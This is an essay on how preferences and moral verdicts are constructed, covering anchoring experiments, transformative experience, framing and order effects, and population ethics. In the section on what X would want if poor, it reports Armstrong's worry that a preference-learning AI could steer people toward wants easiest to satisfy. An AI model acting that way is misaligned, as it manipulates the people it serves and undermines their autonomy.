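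Participants next stated the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. After each answer, a computer drew a random price between 5¢ and 100¢. If this was higher than the participant's price, she heard the sound and received the computer's price, and if it was lower, she got neither. Participants did best by stating their true minimum, since asking for more could only lose them payments they would have accepted, and asking for less could only make them listen for too little money.

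People who had considered 50¢ asked for about 60¢ on average, compared with 40¢ for those who had considered 10¢ and 44¢ for those with no anchor. They listened to fewer sounds as a result, and earned $1.53 instead of $2.16. Everyone went through the three sound lengths three times, and the gap between the groups didn't close. But the prices also rose sensibly with length, from an average of 28¢ for 10 seconds to 49¢ for 30 and 66¢ for a minute, and the ratios between them were much the same whatever the anchor.

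In the next experiment, 90 students used the first three digits of their social security numbers as the anchor, so that 678 became $6.78. Nobody could reasonably take that as a hint about what the sound was worth. The sounds were ten times as long as before, and the payments ten times as large. Students with numbers above the median asked for $5.76 on average, and the rest asked for $3.55. It also mattered whether students priced the shortest or the longest sound first.

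| Length of sound | Average price when lengths increased | Average price when lengths decreased |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

In both columns, prices rise by $1.50 to $1.80 with each step up in length, as if the students knew what they wanted. But every price in one column is nearly $2 lower than the price for the same length in the other, so an economist who saw only one column could infer a different preference depending on which one it was.

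Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. A shopper might think an ordinary bottle of wine is worth somewhere between $5 and $30, and a rare one between $10 and $50. If someone offers her the ordinary bottle for $25, the price falls within her range, so something irrelevant may decide her answer. If she says yes, she can conclude that she should be willing to pay more than $25 for the rare bottle, because it is better. Her later answers are consistent with each other because she derives them from the first, which could easily have been different.

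If so, the first anchor should matter more than later ones. In another experiment, 44 students priced three different but similarly unpleasant sounds. Half considered anchors of 10¢, 50¢ and 90¢ in that order, and the other half considered them in reverse. By the third sound, everyone had considered the same three amounts. The students who had started at 10¢ asked for 45¢, although they had just considered 90¢, and those who had started at 90¢ asked for 63¢. If the students had treated the anchors as information, they should have given the first no special weight.

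The arbitrariness has limits, though. When students ranked the sound among other annoyances, it placed on average just behind missing a bus by a few seconds and just ahead of buying spoiled milk, and the anchor didn't affect its rank. So they had some idea of how bad the sound was, but no settled rate for converting annoyance into money. The problem also arises without money. In another experiment, an anchor about length roughly doubled how long people would endure the sound to avoid drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. But they were again making a trade, this time between two unpleasant things in amounts they had never had to compare.

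In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec argue that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it. In one of their studies, Ariely offered to read poetry to his students. He first asked some of them whether they would pay to listen, and others whether they would listen if he paid them. The first group then offered him money, and the second group asked him for it. Both groups named larger amounts for longer readings.

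### Weaker replications

Other researchers have had trouble getting such large effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), repeated the experiment on consumer goods with students in a laboratory, using random numbers from a computer as anchors. In the original, the correlation between anchor and price ranged from 0.32 to 0.52 across products. In the repeat, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 for 79 students who stated selling prices, with only one statistically significant, and all the correlations were close to zero for 78 students who stated buying prices. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that anchoring is real but small.

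They suggest that their use of computer-generated numbers may be one reason for the difference. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a third of participants thought an anchor taken from their social security number was informative, and in another, 57% thought the experimenter wanted the anchor to influence them. Some of the business students may have been trying to help the experimenter.

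The replications with unpleasant experiences matter more here than those with keyboards, because people have seen keyboards in shops. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the first experiment with the scream in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014). The effect was smaller than in the original and not statistically significant. Tufano had also tested whether an anchor would change the payment people would accept for drinking a foul-tasting liquid, and found no effect.

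Maniadis and his co-authors add a general reason to be cautious about striking first results. Suppose researchers test surprising hypotheses, of which one in ten is true, and their experiments detect 80% of the true effects but also report an effect for 5% of the false hypotheses. Out of every thousand hypotheses, they will report 80 true effects and 45 false ones, so a newly reported effect has only a 64% chance of being real. One or two successful replications would raise that chance considerably, and failed replications would lower it.

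More recent reviews broadly agree, though they differ on the effect of financial incentives. Maniadis and his collaborators combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had reported. Incentives made no discernible difference. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of the wider literature, finds a large effect overall, but reduced or absent effects when the anchor is a random number or when participants have a financial incentive. Anchors have a much more reliable effect on guesses about facts. When Klein and colleagues repeated the classic experiments on factual questions across 36 samples in 2014, the effects were stronger than in the originals.

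So the social security numbers were probably a poor illustration of how far irrelevant things move people's valuations. But weak anchoring doesn't show that the valuations existed beforehand, because people may construct them from considerations that an anchor doesn't affect. Fudenberg and colleagues found no anchoring when people priced simple lotteries, and attributed this to familiarity. Another explanation is that people can work out roughly what a lottery is worth. The average price was $47 for an even chance of $100 and $28 for a one-in-four chance. People could reach prices like these by multiplying, even if they had never thought about such a lottery before. An older study did find strong anchoring for a hypothetical lottery with a 17% chance of $287 and an 83% chance of $18.50, whose value is much harder to work out in one's head.

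### Whether experience steadies preferences

Plott's hypothesis depends on practice, and the evidence about practice is mixed. *It's education, not gender* (Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky, 2017) found that an anchor had more influence on the wage people demanded for a task if they had less education and less labour-market experience. People who have worked for pay may have discovered how much they mind working. They may also just have learned the going rate, which would keep their answers steady even if they had learned nothing about their own preferences.

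Markets can lead people to agree on a price without revealing what they wanted. Ariely and colleagues held auctions for the unpleasant sound in groups of six to eight. The three lowest bidders had to listen, and each received the fourth-lowest bid. Some groups had first considered an anchor of 10¢ and others an anchor of $1. Over nine rounds, bids drew closer together in seven of the eight groups, but each group settled near its own level. The average payment per sound was 59¢ in the high-anchor groups and 8¢ in the low-anchor groups. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (2003) call this "shaping", a process in which people adjust what they think a thing is worth towards the price they see others pay.

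In a later experiment, people stated the lowest price they would accept for a bottle of wine before and after trading it in an auction market. Prices again drew closer together within each trading group. But the random anchor hadn't affected people's prices to begin with, so the experiment couldn't show whether trading removes its influence.

These experiments are a reason to be careful when interpreting growing moral agreement. If people who live among house elves came to share one opinion of them, each might have discovered what she already thought, or their opinions might have shifted towards one another's. One could tell which had happened only by comparing societies that started with different opinions and had no contact with each other.

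Practice is also unavailable in most distant situations. A student can price a noise nine times in twenty-five minutes, but nobody can repeatedly create a race of willing slaves to learn how they feel about it. Plott's hypothesis may be true of noises and wine and still not help here, because it describes when preferences become apparent, not what they are before then.

If people construct a preference while answering, as Slovic holds, then it matters how carefully they are asked. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic recommend that surveys about the value of wetlands or clean air take people through the considerations one by one. They compare the designers of such surveys to "architects, working to build a defensible expression of value". This seems sensible for wetlands, because most people can understand what is at stake once someone explains it. It is less clear that it would work for experiences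 that nobody can explain in advance.

### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some important decisions are of this kind. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire and can't try it first. All your friends have already done it. They tell you that it's wonderful and that they would never go back, but also that you can't understand what it's like until you are one.

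According to Paul, an experience can teach you something you had no other way of knowing, as eating a durian teaches you how durians taste. It can also change what you care about. She calls an experience that does both transformative, and thinks having a first child is usually one. Before the birth, a woman doesn't know what it will be like to love this child. Afterwards, she may no longer want the career or freedom she had been afraid of losing.

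This is a problem for the standard theory of rational choice, which says that a person should list the possible outcomes of each option, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. When a woman asks herself what it would be like to be a mother and whether she would be happy, she seems to be doing an informal version of this. Paul objects that she can't assign the values, because they depend on what the experience is like, which she can't know. Even if she knew, she would have to decide whether to use the values she has now or the ones she would have as a mother.

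Paul argues against the ordinary advice to imagine life with a child and ask whether it would suit you. The argument doesn't apply to every new experience, and Paul accepts that people can know a shark attack would be bad without having been through one. The argument also doesn't apply to every reason for or against having a child. A woman who is already looking after a sick brother might decide against it because she has no time, and she can know that without knowing what motherhood is like.

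She suggests choosing instead by asking whether you want to discover who you would become. Some people will find this attractive, but every transformative experience offers such a discovery, so the suggestion gives much the same reason to become a parent, a vampire or a willing slave.

### Pettigrew's reply

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (2015) that standard decision theory can handle a person's uncertainty about her own future values. She can assign probabilities to them, as people often do with other relevant facts they don't know. Utility is the theory's measure of how much someone values an outcome. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that an experience will leave her with the *i*th of several possible sets of values, and *u*ᵢ is the utility the experience would then have for her, its expected utility is the sum of *p*ᵢ × *u*ᵢ.

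Suppose a woman thinks there is a 70% chance that she would value being a mother at 8 and a 30% chance at −6. She values her present life, which she knows well, at 3. The expected utility of having a child is 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 6 = 3.8, which is more than 3, so she should have one. She can do this calculation without knowing what motherhood is like if she has an idea of how likely she is to be glad of it, which she can get from what other parents tell her, particularly those who resemble her.

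Paul worries that someone who decides this way hands over a deeply personal choice to statistics about strangers. The worry has some force, but a patient who accepts a surgeon's figures on how often people regret an operation does the same, and we don't usually think he has stopped deciding for himself. On the narrower question, Pettigrew's case that someone can choose rationally without knowing what the experience is like seems stronger.

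His reply leaves other problems open, including how to set the scale of the utilities. A utility function represents how someone ranks her options, gambles included, and doubling all its numbers leaves those rankings unchanged. So the preferences of the woman who regrets having a child don't determine whether we should write her utility as −6 or −12. With −12, the expected utility of having a child falls to 2, and the woman deciding should stay as she is. To choose between the two figures, she must compare how strongly two possible future versions of herself feel. People do make rough comparisons like this, but the theory doesn't include a method for making them.

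The probabilities can also be hard to estimate. A prospective parent can draw on the experience of millions of parents, and in Paul's story a prospective vampire can at least ask friends who have become vampires, but nobody has lived in a world of willing slaves or as an inexact computer copy of herself. Anyone who assigns a 70% chance to liking such a life has little evidence for that number and may be constructing it much as Slovic thinks people construct prices.

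The most serious difficulty is that the calculation takes the later values at face value. The wizard described earlier brainwashes people into wanting to serve. If his spell is reliable, the victim can be 99% sure that she will love her new life, so according to the formula she should volunteer. Most people would say that her future contentment is part of what is wrong with the spell. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew lets a person give weight to her past and present values as well as her future ones. If she puts enough weight on the present, she will refuse the wizard. But a shy teenager who used the same weights might also refuse to leave home, although she would later be glad she had gone. Pettigrew gives people considerable freedom to choose the weights, so the formula can reproduce their opinion that the two cases differ without explaining why they do.

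### What X would want if poor

A similar difficulty arises in a more ordinary example of Armstrong's, in which he compares three statements about what a well-off person, X, would want after becoming poor. The first is that X would in fact put spending before saving. The second is X's present opinion, "If I were poor, I would prioritise saving over consumption." In the third, X says that a poor X would ask a personal accountant for the best plan for poor people.

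Armstrong dismisses the third opinion because it rests on a mistake about what poverty is like. That is fair, but the opinion may reflect a preference worth keeping. X apparently wants to take expert advice about money, and if someone explained that poor people don't have personal accountants, X might say that a free debt adviser would do. It makes sense to correct X's beliefs and ask again. But a person with accurate beliefs about poverty could still hold the second opinion, so better information won't necessarily remove its conflict with the first.

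The second statement sounds like a prediction, and as a prediction it is wrong, since X would spend first. It can also express a meta-preference, a wish to be the sort of person who saves even when money is short. X has that wish now, but acting on it would bind a later X who no longer shares it. If X locks some money away today and later can't get at it to repair the heating, X, now poor, may be angry with the earlier, richer X, who had never had to choose between savings and a warm house.

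X doesn't have the preference described in the first statement and may never have it. That is a reason not to call it X's true preference, even though it is what X would want when the question actually matters. What X would want also depends on how X became poor. Armstrong mentions medical bankruptcy, alcoholism and a dubious investment. Someone ruined by hospital bills might spend what is left on comfort, having learned not to count on a long future. An alcoholic might spend it on drink and hate wanting to. Someone who lost everything on one bad investment might become extremely careful. So the question "What would X want if poor?" is incomplete in the same way as "What would this student charge to hear the sound for 300 seconds?", where the answer was $5.56 or $3.65, depending on which sound came first.

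Someone who can choose how X reaches a situation can also choose what X will prefer there. Armstrong worries about an AI that learns what people want and then tries to provide it. If the AI went by what X would want on arrival, and could influence how X got there, it might steer X towards whichever wants were easiest to satisfy. Doctors have a milder version of this power. Slovic reports an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean that if patients construct their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor can't simply inform them and then defer to what they want, because the explanation has helped to produce it. MacLean thinks doctors should be aware of this influence and take care not to dominate, but he doesn't conclude that they should go back to deciding for their patients.

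Armstrong doesn't think either of X's two remaining preferences should always win. He wants a way of combining them that gives an acceptable result whichever gets priority, and suggests that a person might agree to freeze her preferences at some point so that later ones can't overturn the result. This would remove any reason to manipulate the path her preferences take, since wants acquired along the way would no longer count. But X would then have to live in poverty according to opinions formed while comfortable, including any that a month of being poor would have corrected.

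## Whether verdicts on strange cases are evidence

Philosophers often ask people to judge situations that nobody will ever face, and they treat the answers as evidence. If a reader says it was wrong to create the house elf, her verdict could be evidence of what she values, or evidence that creating him really was wrong. If she made up her mind while answering, her verdict shows little about what she valued beforehand. But it may still be correct, just as a juror with no opinion before the trial can reach the right verdict.

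Philosophers call a judgement about a case an intuition if it seems true to a person without being inferred from anything else. Almost everyone accepts that intuitions can be wrong, but philosophers disagree about whether they become much less trustworthy as cases get stranger.

### Why philosophers imagine strange cases

Real cases usually differ in too many ways to show which difference matters. In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels asked whether killing someone is in itself worse than letting him die. Real killers tend to have worse motives than people who fail to help, so comparing them wouldn't answer the question. Rachels therefore imagined two cases with the same motive and outcome. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but he finds that his cousin has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. Most readers think Jones is as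 bad as Smith, and Rachels concluded that killing isn't in itself worse.

Scientists reason in much the same way when they change one variable and hold the rest constant. *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* (2022) uses this comparison to classify what can go wrong. An experiment lacks internal validity if something other than the intended factor could explain the result, and it lacks external validity if the result doesn't carry over to other settings. Rachels's pair may lack external validity, because both men are so wicked that readers could overlook a difference that would matter between two decent doctors. The essay argues that such problems don't refute the method in general. That seems right, since we can address this one by imagining the two doctors as well.

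Strange cases also test principles that are meant to hold everywhere. Someone who says that more happiness always makes an outcome better is making a claim about imaginary outcomes as well as real ones, and a single counterexample would refute it. Elster (2011), in *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?*, asks whether a counterexample may involve things like ray guns and creatures that don't exist. One objection to using such counterexamples is that moral principles exist to guide people in this world, so what they imply in others doesn't matter. Another is that people can't judge such cases reliably.

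Whether the objection about relevance succeeds depends on what a principle is for. "Keep your promises" can be a good rule for us even if it would be a bad one for telepaths. But if someone says promises matter *only* because breaking them disappoints people, she is offering an explanation, and we can test it on a secret promise to a dying man even if nobody ever makes such a promise. *A Moderate Defence of the Use of Thought Experiments in Applied Ethics* (2011) similarly holds that whether a case is possible matters less than how the argument uses it.

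Derek Parfit took much the same view. In a passage that *Experiment THIS!* quotes, he calls a case "deeply impossible" if it breaks the laws of nature, as opposed to being only technically impossible. He thought even a deeply impossible case could be useful, and pointed out that Einstein had asked what he would see if he travelled beside a beam of light.

Physical possibility is also a poor guide to how hard a case is to judge. An answer on AskPhilosophers distinguishes unlikely events in our world from changes to that world. A reader can add Kamm's rescue machine to the world she knows without changing anything else, much as Armstrong added lasers, but a race of willing slaves would change work, law and family life.

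### What an imaginary case leaves out

Kathleen Wilkes thought many philosophers had ignored the world surrounding their imagined cases. In *Real People* (1988), she discusses a case in which people divide like amoebae, which philosophers use to ask whether either half would be the original person. Wilkes asks how often this happens, whether people can predict or prevent it, and what becomes of marriage in such a society. A physicist's thought experiment changes one thing against a background that physicists understand, but readers of the amoeba case have to guess what else would change if people divided, and their ideas about who is the same person depend on those other things.

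Sometimes an author can supply the missing background, for example by stipulating that only one person has ever divided and that it won't happen again. But the gaps in the house elf's story seem to matter more. Readers may judge his case differently depending on whether he could come to dislike his work, whether his children will have to serve too, and whether his maker could have given him some other enjoyment just as easily.

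In *Exceptional Persons* (1998), Tamar Szabó Gendler raises a problem that remains even when readers have all the details and agree about the case. When philosophers separate bodily from mental continuity, as in the story of the traveller copied on Mars, they see which of the two people's judgements follow and infer that it is also what matters in ordinary cases. Gendler doubts this inference because people may make sense of an exceptional case by comparing it with normal ones. Similarly, we count adoptive parents as parents because they do what parents normally do, but this doesn't show that birth has no place in our ordinary idea of parenthood.

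Jonathan Dancy (1985), in *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics*, doubts that verdicts on imaginary cases transfer to real ones at all. He thinks a second case can share every feature relevant to our judgement of the first and still not require the same judgement, because a further feature of the second case can change how much the shared ones matter. He therefore considers it hopeless to extract a principle from an imaginary case and apply it to a real one. Imaginary cases also lack detail. We can learn more about a real theft by investigating it, but an imaginary theft has only the details given in the story. Readers have to leave the gaps empty or fill them in, and two readers may do this differently.

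This is a good reason to be careful, but real cases can lack detail too. A newspaper report of a theft may be only a few lines long, and most readers will never learn more. Stoner and Swartwood (2017), in *Fanciful Examples*, defend invented cases on similar grounds. They argue that the usual complaints apply to the misuse of any kind of example, not to fanciful ones in particular.

Edouard Machery argues in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017) that philosophers' favourite cases are unusual and separate features that normally occur together, which lets something irrelevant, such as the wording, decide the answer. He concludes that philosophers should largely stop relying on verdicts about such cases. If this psychological explanation is right, irrelevant changes should affect verdicts on unusual cases more than verdicts on ordinary ones, which psychologists can test.

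### Order effects among philosophers

Most of the evidence comes from the trolley problem, a family of cases about killing one person to save five. In one version, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and you can flip a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a man into its path. Many people would flip the switch but not push the man. The doctrine of double effect would justify this difference, because it holds that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect.

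*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of the cases affected professional philosophers about as much as anyone else. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman repeated the test on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated flipping the switch and one other act, either pushing the man or dropping him through a trapdoor, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (extremely bad). The averages below combine the philosophers with the other academics.

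| Act | Average rating when first | Average rating when second |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the man | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Dropping the man | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Flipping the switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

People who have just condemned pushing seem reluctant to approve of flipping the switch, which looks similar. But people who have just approved of flipping the switch still condemn pushing. The share who rated flipping and pushing as equally good or bad was 24% when the switch came first and 45% when it came second.

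Even if the earlier case taught people something relevant to the later one, everyone had read both by the end, so people who simply learned from comparing them should have reached the same conclusion in either order.

Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found that the effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion about the trolley problem before the experiment. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when the switch case came first, compared with 56% when it came second.

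The order of the cases might also affect which principles philosophers accept. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that the doctrine of double effect was endorsed by 62% of philosophers who saw the switch case first and 46% of those who saw it second. This suggested that philosophers were choosing principles to fit verdicts that the order had influenced. But in the larger study, the figures were 59% and 62%, so it is unclear whether the effect on principles is real.

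Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, replies that expertise with thought experiments involves considering a case within a debate and alongside related cases, so we shouldn't expect philosophers to do better than laypeople on a questionnaire. Philosophers do work this way. A journal article on the trolley problem goes through years of criticism from people who first met the cases in different orders. But critics can correct a bias only if some of them don't share it. A later study by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann, introduced in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested ethicists and laypeople for five known biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, though in some cases slightly less than the laypeople.

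### How many verdicts framing changes

Wording can also change a verdict. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Given this wording, 72% of people chose the safe programme. When Tversky and Kahneman instead said that 400 people would die under that programme, 22% chose it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers similar problems, and 32% chose the risky programme when the wording was about saving people and 79% when it was about deaths.

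David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, they would be right to answer differently depending on the wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then influence answers to the second problem people read as much as answers to the first, but in their study it had less influence on the second.

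McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. On average, describing the same options in positive or negative terms shifted moral judgements by 0.50 standard deviations when different people read each version. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the published record. Adding 93 imputed results to correct for this lowered the estimate to 0.22.

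These figures are hard to interpret, because a shift in the average could mean that everyone moves slightly or that a few people reverse their verdicts. If attitudes are normally distributed and the line between "right" and "wrong" lies halfway between the two groups' averages, a shift of 0.50 standard deviations would move about 20% of people across the line, and a shift of 0.22 would move about 9%.

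Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, argued in 2008 that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without further support. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that this depends on how many verdicts would change. She discusses an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron about a man who lies to sell a car that is likely to break down. Participants rated the lie when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% thought it worse to deceive the friend than the stranger, compared with 66% when the friend came first. Demaree-Cotton infers that order determined the verdict of 22% of people and that the other 78% would have given the same verdict either way. According to McDonald and colleagues, her overall figure is about 80%.

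They object that a difference between two groups can understate the chance that a particular person would change her mind, since people can move in both directions. In the car experiment, at least 22% must have been sensitive to order, but it could have been as many as 46%, if 34% thought deceiving the friend worse only when the stranger came first and 12% thought so only when the friend came first. Demaree-Cotton's 78% is therefore the most that could have been stable. It may be close to the truth if hardly anyone moves against the general trend, as she assumes.

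To find out how many people change their minds, researchers have to show the same person both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four kinds of framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgements are unreliable. A weakness of this method is that participants may notice the repetition and try to be consistent.

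None of these experiments gives much support to Machery's prediction about unusual cases. Selling a bad car is an ordinary wrong, but the share of people who distinguished the friend from the stranger changed by 22 percentage points when the order was reversed. The change was 21 points for flipping the switch and pushing the man. These studies used different participants and questions, so the close match may be a coincidence, but it doesn't suggest that strangeness makes verdicts less stable. Pushing someone in front of a boxcar is at least as odd as flipping a switch, yet the verdict on pushing hardly moved. Perhaps verdicts are unstable when the considerations on each side seem nearly equal, which happens in ordinary life too.

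The trolley problem is also not very morally distant. Everyone who reads it knows what death is and why it is bad, so we can't infer from the results how stable verdicts would be about a being that enjoys servitude.

### Stable verdicts that may be wrong

Joshua Knobe is a founder of experimental philosophy, which uses surveys and experiments to study philosophical intuitions. He expected these intuitions to be unstable but changed his mind. *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (Knobe, 2021) reviews the experiments that had persuaded him and many others that intuitions were unstable. Several seemed to show that people judge more harshly when they feel disgusted for an unrelated reason, such as a foul smell. But a meta-analysis of 51 studies with 5,102 participants found an effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which vanished after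 a correction for publication bias. One experiment with 57 people found that a bitter drink made moral judgements much harsher, but a replication with 1,137 people found no such effect.

Knobe's review also covers a case from the theory of knowledge. Mr Truetemp has a device in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, but he doesn't know it is there. Early results suggested that people's opinions on whether he *knows* the temperature depended on which case they had read beforehand. Three later studies found no such effect.

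So the order effects in the trolley problem, which did replicate, may be unusual. Most of Knobe's evidence about situations concerns the surroundings of the person judging, and he doesn't deny that the wording of a case can matter. Critics also dispute his view that intuitions are similar across groups of people. *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (Stich and Machery 2023) calls his picture of the research radically misleading, and Stephen Downes quotes its count of 90 studies that report demographic differences. Knobe answers in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* that even these studies show surprising similarity between groups.

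Even stable verdicts could be wrong. In one large cross-cultural survey, 47% of people thought that someone could have free will in a universe where earlier events determine everything, and 53% thought not. If the question has a single correct answer, at least 47% of the participants must be mistaken, however consistently they answer. On The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Knobe describes a conflict among his own opinions. He thinks that a careless person who harms nobody deserves little blame, that someone who does the same thing and causes harm deserves a lot, and that the outcome alone can't affect how much blame a person deserves. These opinions can't all be true, but he says each is completely stable.

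The car experiment shows that reframing can reveal only a small part of the possible error. If 22% of people answer differently depending on the order, they must be wrong in one of the two orders, so on average at least 11% of the verdicts are mistaken. But across both orders, 77% of participants thought it worse to deceive the friend, so at least 23% were wrong whichever answer is correct. Disagreement alone therefore guarantees more error than the order effect does. Neither result can show that the majority is right.

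Unstable verdicts can be good evidence of a mistake without showing which verdict is mistaken. Stable verdicts pass one test, but they may still be wrong, just as a set of scales can give the same wrong reading every time. To find out whether a verdict or a reading is correct, we have to compare it with something else.

### Imagined and real choices

Verdicts on imagined cases can be compared with what people do when they really face the choice. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) put people in front of two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. A machine would soon give the five a painful but harmless shock, unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock. Of the people who faced this choice, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of another group, who only imagined it, said they would.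 People's answers to a set of trolley problems also did not predict who would press the button.

This is awkward for anyone who uses trolley problems to predict behaviour. Philosophers mainly use them to ask what a person ought to do, and someone can fail to do what she correctly thinks she ought to. Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene replied in 2019 that critics had misunderstood what trolley dilemmas are best for. In the mouse experiment, though, people who actually faced the choice were *more* willing to harm one to spare five, so the gap can't be explained by a lack of nerve to act on their principles. Perhaps the imagined choice was misleading, or perhaps pressure made people act on a cruder principle than they would accept on reflection.

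In *What We Say and What We Do* (2012), Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues had already tested choices that affected human beings. Participants could keep money or give it up to spare another person electric shocks. In a brief hypothetical version, most said they wouldn't hurt someone for money, but nearly everyone who faced the real choice did so to some extent. When a second study added detail to the hypothetical version, the answers moved closer to what people really did. This supports Dancy's point about thin cases, since participants given few details seem to have filled in the rest too favourably to themselves. It doesn't show that the real choices were morally better, and it is hard to believe that they were.

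### A vast population with lives barely worth living

Nobody can compare an imagined verdict with a real choice when the choice concerns trillions of people. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares a population of at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life, to a much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. If the outcome with more total welfare is always better, then the second population is better as long as it is large enough. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and most readers share his reaction.

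Suppose the first population has 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 100, where 0 is the level at which a life stops being worth living. Its total welfare is one trillion. If each person in the second population has a welfare of 1, its total is higher once it has more than a trillion people. At any level of welfare above zero, a large enough population will have the higher total.

Parfit knew that we couldn't produce such a population, but he denied that this makes the case too strange to judge. He contrasted it with Robert Nozick's utility monster, a being who gets so much more out of resources than anyone else that maximising welfare would mean giving it everything. Parfit thought that we can't imagine a life millions of times better than our own, but that we can imagine a life barely worth living, and then only have to imagine very many such lives.

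John Broome doubts that we can take this last step. In *Weighing Lives* (2004), he says of populations in the tens of billions that "these numbers are beyond intuition." He compares moral judgement to building bridges. People with long experience of wood could judge by eye whether a log would hold, but when they began to build long steel bridges, they misjudged by eye and had to calculate. On this view, our moral intuitions come from dealing with small numbers of people, and we should rely on theory for large ones.

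There is good evidence that people respond poorly to large numbers. In a survey from the 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked different groups how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. But Broome's comparison with engineering supports theory less than it seems to, because engineers know that their calculations work when the bridges stay up. If a theory of value implies that we should choose a trillion lives barely worth living, we can check it only against other judgements about value.

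Michael Huemer, in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), suggests several reasons why people might wrongly reject the Repugnant Conclusion. They may imagine living in each world and choose the one they would prefer, although the larger world also contains people who would otherwise never exist. They may fail to grasp large numbers, or to see that many small benefits can add up to a big one. They may also undervalue lives barely worth living because they picture miserable lives instead.

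These suggestions would explain the reaction if it is mistaken, but they don't show that it is. For that, Huemer compares three worlds.

| World | People and their welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million at 100 | 100 million |
| 2 | The same 1 million at 101, and 99 million more at 1 | 200 million |
| 3 | The same 100 million people as in World 2, all at 3 | 300 million |

World 2 seems better than World 1, because everyone in World 1 gains and the extra people have lives worth living. World 3 seems better than World 2, because the same people exist and their welfare is more equal and higher both in total and on average. If both judgments are right, it seems to follow that World 3 is better than World 1. A larger population with very low welfare is then better than a small flourishing one, and we can reach Parfit's version by choosing different numbers.

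Huemer's argument doesn't depend on large numbers. If we divide every population by a million, World 1 contains one person at 100, World 2 contains that person at 101 and 99 others at 1, and World 3 contains a hundred people at 3. Anyone can picture a hundred people, but many of us would still hesitate to say that World 3 is better than World 1. So Broome's distrust of large numbers can't fully explain the hesitation. The rest may come from the difficulty of imagining a welfare of 3, which could mean a life of mild, uneventful contentment or one in which great joys only just outweigh terrible suffering. Readers may react differently to each.

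*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants, on what people think about such comparisons. Participants generally preferred populations with higher total welfare, but also those with higher average welfare. They gave more weight to the total when prompted to reflect. They thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. But they also tended to approve of adding suffering people to a miserable world if the new people suffered less than the existing ones, since this raises the average.

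Almost every moral philosopher would call that last verdict a mistake, because the newcomers' lives are bad for them and help nobody. The verdict also seems to conflict with the participants' own opinion that creating unhappy people is bad. This is a better reason to distrust it than the strangeness of the case. The effect of reflection is harder to interpret. Participants who came to care more about the total may have corrected an error, or the instruction to reflect may have encouraged them to do arithmetic. We could treat the change as progress only if we already thought that the total matters more than they had first supposed.

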